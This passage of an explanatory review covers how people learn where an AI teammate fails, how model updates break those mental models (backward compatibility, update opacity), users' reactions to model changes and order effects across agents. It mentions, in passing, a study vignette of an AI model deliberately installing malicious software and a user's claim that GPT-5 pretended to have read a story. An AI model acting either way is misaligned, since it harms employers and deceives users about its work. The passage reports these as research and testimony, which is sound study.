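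### Being told and finding out

Telling people about a convention can spare them much trial and error. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) describes Hanabi agents trained to follow a written instruction. One agent treated colour hints as a signal to play the cards they pointed to, and another did the same with number hints. Ten people each played one game with one agent after reading its instruction, and one game with the other without reading anything. The average score was 18.7 with the instruction and 7.8 without it.

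Almost the whole difference came from games that ended early. Six of the ten uninformed players lost all three lives and scored zero, compared with one of the informed players. The other games averaged about 20 points in both groups. The one-paragraph description therefore helped mostly by keeping people from misreading hints, the mistake that experienced players kept making with Other-Play. It was accurate because the agent had trained to match it. An agent that develops its code through self-play comes with no such description, so people would have to work one out from its games.

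Through play, people can notice patterns that the developer missed, whereas a lesson can include only patterns somebody has already found in the test cases. One worker in Cabrera and colleagues' study, who saw no notes, worked out that the AI was good at identifying the general type of bird but might get the exact kind wrong. The two groups of birds it was weak on had this pattern in common. Players also learn from the cases they meet, so they have less need to decide whether a phrase like "related to sociology" applies. But many never find the pattern. In an earlier study by Mozannar's group, participants had to describe where a simulated AI went wrong, and only half got it right. Those who did went on to perform significantly better.

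Lessons are most valuable where people learn slowly or not at all through play. A player might need thousands of rounds to see a rare failure often enough to learn it, but can read about it in a few seconds. The lender who had wrongly stopped accepting an AI's advice on self-employed applicants could also discover the mistake from a test report.

In no study here did researchers give one group a description and another group the same cases to learn from, then test both on where the AI will fail, but two studies come close. In Mozannar and colleagues' photograph task, the group that practised with feedback but read no descriptions scored 80.4%, against 82.6% for the group with full lessons. The 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups also practised on different kinds of photographs, because the researchers used another program to choose them for the first group.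 The result is compatible with practice accounting for much of the lessons' effect.

Cabrera and colleagues tracked accuracy over their 30 cases. On the reviews, workers with and without notes started at about the same level, but those with notes pulled ahead, gaining about 0.6 points per case. On the birds, workers with notes were better from the start and gained about 0.3 points per case. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers took this as a sign that the notes speed up learning. But the notes stayed on the screen throughout, and workers apparently received no feedback on their answers, so those without notes had little chance to learn from the AI's errors.

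A fairer comparison would give two groups of people the same amount of time with the same AI. One group would read descriptions of the kinds of cases the AI often gets wrong and then practise, while the other would spend all its time on cases with feedback. Both would then predict the AI's success on new cases, including some that only resemble the kinds described, because the lessons about GPT-3.5 misled people on such cases.

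## What happens to a player's understanding when the AI changes?

What players learn about an AI teammate can go out of date when the AI changes, just as lessons about GPT-3.5's weaknesses are little use with a newer model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy whether patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor still trusts the AI on these patients, she will accept its wrong predictions.

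### A better AI and a worse team

Suppose an old model gets 80 of 100 cases right, and the 20 it gets wrong are the small circles. A person who has learned this overrides it on small circles and accepts its other answers. In Marvin's game, accepting a right answer earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and overriding earns nothing, so this person earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents.

The new model makes only 15 errors, but 8 of them are in cases that used to be safe. A person who keeps the old rule accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and earns

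72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents,

half as much as before. The new model also gets 13 of the small circles right, but the person gains nothing from this because they still override it there.

A player who never learned the old model's errors and accepted everything would have earned nothing with it, but earns 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents with the new model. The update therefore helps this player and hurts one who had learned the boundary perfectly.

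A person who learns the new boundary as well as the old one will earn 340 cents per 100 cases, only 20 more than with the old model. If they keep using the old rule for the first 100 cases, they will need another 800 cases to make up the 160 cents they lost.

### Measuring compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to mental models. An update is compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right on every case where the person trusted the old version and the old version was right. A developer with many users can't know what each of them trusts, so the researchers also define a score that leaves the users out:

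C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example, C is 72/80, or 90%. The table compares three possible updates, all of which raise the model's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

| Where the new model's 15 errors fall | Compatibility score | Earnings with the old rule | Earnings after learning the new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the small circles | 100% | 320 cents | 340 cents |
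| 7 among the small circles, 8 elsewhere | 90% | 160 cents | 340 cents |
| All elsewhere | 81% | 20 cents | 340 cents |

Even a score of 90% here means losing half the earnings, because each new error lowers them by 20 cents. The score also gives equal weight to every case the AI used to get right, although a new error does no harm if the person was already overriding the AI on that kind of case.

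Developers can train a new model to avoid new errors. A common way to train a classifier is to minimise a loss L, which is −log p for each example, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues minimise

L + λD

instead. D equals L if the old model got the example right, and is zero otherwise. The weight λ sets how much new errors matter. With λ = 1, each example that the old model got right counts twice. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, a 2020 follow-up, adjusts the penalty to the individual user. In one of its tests, the improvement ranged from about 4% for one group of people to 60% for another.

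To see whether ordinary training produces compatible updates, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this for three prediction tasks, with two kinds of model.

| Compatibility score | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 72% | 53% |
| Will a borrower fail to pay? | 66% | 63% |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 40% | 76% |

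The new model ranked cases by risk better than the old one in all six comparisons, but better ranking does not guarantee more correct answers. If the new hospital model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right, it could be more accurate overall only if the old one had been right less than 62.5% of the time.

The penalty at first raised compatibility with little loss of performance, but further increases reduced performance more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the new model also copied the weaker model's unreliable confidence. The longer version of the paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), also concludes that developers can often make an update more compatible while still improving accuracy.

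### The update experiment

Bansal and colleagues also tested updates on people, using the Marvin game. Workers played 150 rounds with Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first. At round 75, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85% for three groups. In one group, Marvin's error boundary stayed the same. In the compatible group, the boundary shrank by going from two features to three, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. In the incompatible group, it also went from two features to three, but the new boundary included objects that Marvin used to get right.

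Workers who got the incompatible update earned less than workers whose AI teammate, Marvin, never improved, while those who got the compatible update earned more. Performance dropped after the disruption and levelled off before the game ended, so people took at most 75 rounds to settle into new behaviour in this simple game.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the incompatible group's lower earnings to workers having to relearn where Marvin failed. The longer rule cannot fully explain the difference, because the compatible group's rule also grew from two features to three and its workers earned more.

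The gain from the compatible update is harder to interpret, because a worker who kept overriding Marvin on all blue squares would earn nothing from its improvement on the large ones. Some workers may have noticed that they could now trust Marvin on large blue squares. Others may never have learned to override it on blue squares, and so lost less once it made fewer errors.

### Does a warning help?

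Without a warning, a person may take the first new errors for bad luck. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the AI has changed. They expect the old version to fail on 1% of the cases where they trust it and a changed version to fail on 10%, as the new model in the example does. If every tenth trusted case goes wrong, each set of ten multiplies the odds of a change by

10 × (0.90 / 0.99)⁹ ≈ 4.2.

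After three wrong answers, the person would estimate a 44% chance that the AI had changed, and after four, a 77% chance. A notice of the update would spare them this delay, but they still wouldn't know where the new errors are. It could also make them too careful. In the example, someone who ignored the update would still earn 160 cents, while someone who stopped accepting the AI's answers altogether would earn nothing.

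*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this lack of insight into what an update has changed "update opacity", and argues that it is worst for users who know the old system well and trust it. Bansal and colleagues doubt that developers can always solve it by retraining users, because updates may come too often, change too many things at once, or be impossible to summarise in a way people can understand.

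Showing people the old and new versions side by side may help more than a notice. In the experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people watched an agent collect coloured balls on a small grid and corrected moves they disagreed with. The computer then picked a new version of the agent that best matched their corrections. Each participant went through five updates. The researchers told those who would compare versions that an update could make the agent worse. The analysis covered 280 people in four groups.

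One group got only a text notice, and the new version replaced the old one automatically. The other three groups watched both versions play and chose which to keep. One group watched them on the board they had just given feedback on, one on a random board, and one on a board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest score difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again. Yet people who saw the same board rated the demonstration higher for how well it showed the effect of their feedback.

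The agents that people ended up with averaged 9.77 points in the contrasting-board group and 8.11 in the notice-only group. The notice-only group could not refuse an update, so the experiment does not show whether a notice improves people's judgement. The demonstrations required the researchers to know how well both versions scored on many boards, which is easy in a game but harder for an AI that gives medical advice. Participants had to decide which version was better, but they did not have to predict where the new one would fail.

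The blurred-photograph study can't settle whether a notice helps either, because it announced the update to everyone.

### When people's language model changes

Chat logs give some evidence of what people do when they switch to a new language model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of a public chatbot page between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated the wording of a request, such as "can you help me", from the task. Users typically settled on a few ways of wording requests within three to five sessions.

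GPT-4 became fully available on the page in October 2023, and 246 users had enough sessions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare. In their last few GPT-3.5 sessions, each of them worded their requests very similarly. Their first few GPT-4 sessions differed from those GPT-3.5 sessions about as much as a beginner's early sessions differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a new model may lead people to start exploring again.

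However, the study compared old sessions with new ones, so a user who swapped one fixed wording for another would produce the same result without exploring. Users also chose when to try GPT-4 and may have used it for different tasks, and the study found that people word different kinds of task differently. It looked at no more than five sessions after the switch, so it can't show how long old habits last. A change in wording also doesn't show that people had learned where GPT-4 fails.

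*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of prompts that left the model to infer what the user wanted changed by 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much newer models can infer. But the study did not follow the same people over time, and people who began using ChatGPT later may write prompts differently.

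Users protested when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most of them. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o. Some users had learned its quirks and built their prompts and routines around them, and felt the change had wiped out this work. A Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction, accused GPT-5 of pretending to have read a story. If so, GPT-5 made a new error on a task for which the user had learned to trust GPT-4o.

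Users also complained about how little notice they got, a subject that recurs in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the protest. These complaints show that people want a warning, but not that one would help them relearn. People who adapted easily had little reason to post. OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, so some protesters could return to the model they knew.

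### Meeting a different agent

People can carry their expectations of an AI from one task to the next even when they know that the task has changed. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment, later reanalysed in *The Belief Update Gate*, in which people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel and picture questions. For every 10 points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since an AI that is good at grammar may well be good at travel planning too.

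People also revised these expectations only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. *The Belief Update Gate*, by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of ratings did not change after feedback, while the ratings that did change moved by nearly the full amount. A person may therefore keep an outdated expectation for several rounds and then revise it sharply, although some of the unchanged ratings could reflect rounding.

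A bad experience with one AI system can make people more cautious about AI in general. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had people read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work. In the second of their two experiments, with 684 participants, people thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was described as an AI, but did not think worse of humans in general when it was described as a human. These participants read a story about misconduct, so the result is only indirect evidence about players who have seen an agent make mistakes.

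In Overcooked, stepping aside after a collision should work with any chef that does not give way, but keeping clear of a particular corner helps only with a chef that always goes there. Hanabi players can carry over a wrong expectation from one AI to another. This seems to have happened in the 2017 experiment, where people's scores with the Outer agent fell as they gained experience with agents that planned their hints.

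Many studies have the same people play with several agents, but they usually randomise the order instead of studying its effects. *CooT*, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) all did this. So did *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), in which 71 people played two games with each of four agents that they could tell apart only by colour. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 130 students played with two agents in each of five kitchens. The agents came in random order, but the order of the kitchens was fixed.

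Randomising the order in which players meet two agents does not always make the comparison fair. Suppose players score 60 with whichever agent, A or B, they meet first. Playing with A teaches them a habit that lowers their later score with B to 50, but playing with B does not affect their later score with A. If half the players start with each agent, A averages 60 and B averages 55, so A looks better even though a newcomer would do equally well with either.

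A few studies have measured order effects. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played three negotiation games with different kinds of AI help. Their average gain on the study's scale was 0.556 in the first game, 0.557 in the second and slightly higher in the third, but none of the differences was significant. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose between the first set of games and the second. These comparisons combine all the agents at each position in the order, so they can show the effects of general practice but not whether what people learned from one agent helped or hurt them with the next.

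To find out whether playing with one agent affects how people play with the next, researchers would have to compare players' scores with the same agent according to which agent came before it. The *CooT* study has too few players for this. Its 36 players each changed agents three times, for 108 changes across 12 possible ordered pairs of agents, or about nine per pair. With only two agents, 36 players would provide 18 changes for each order.
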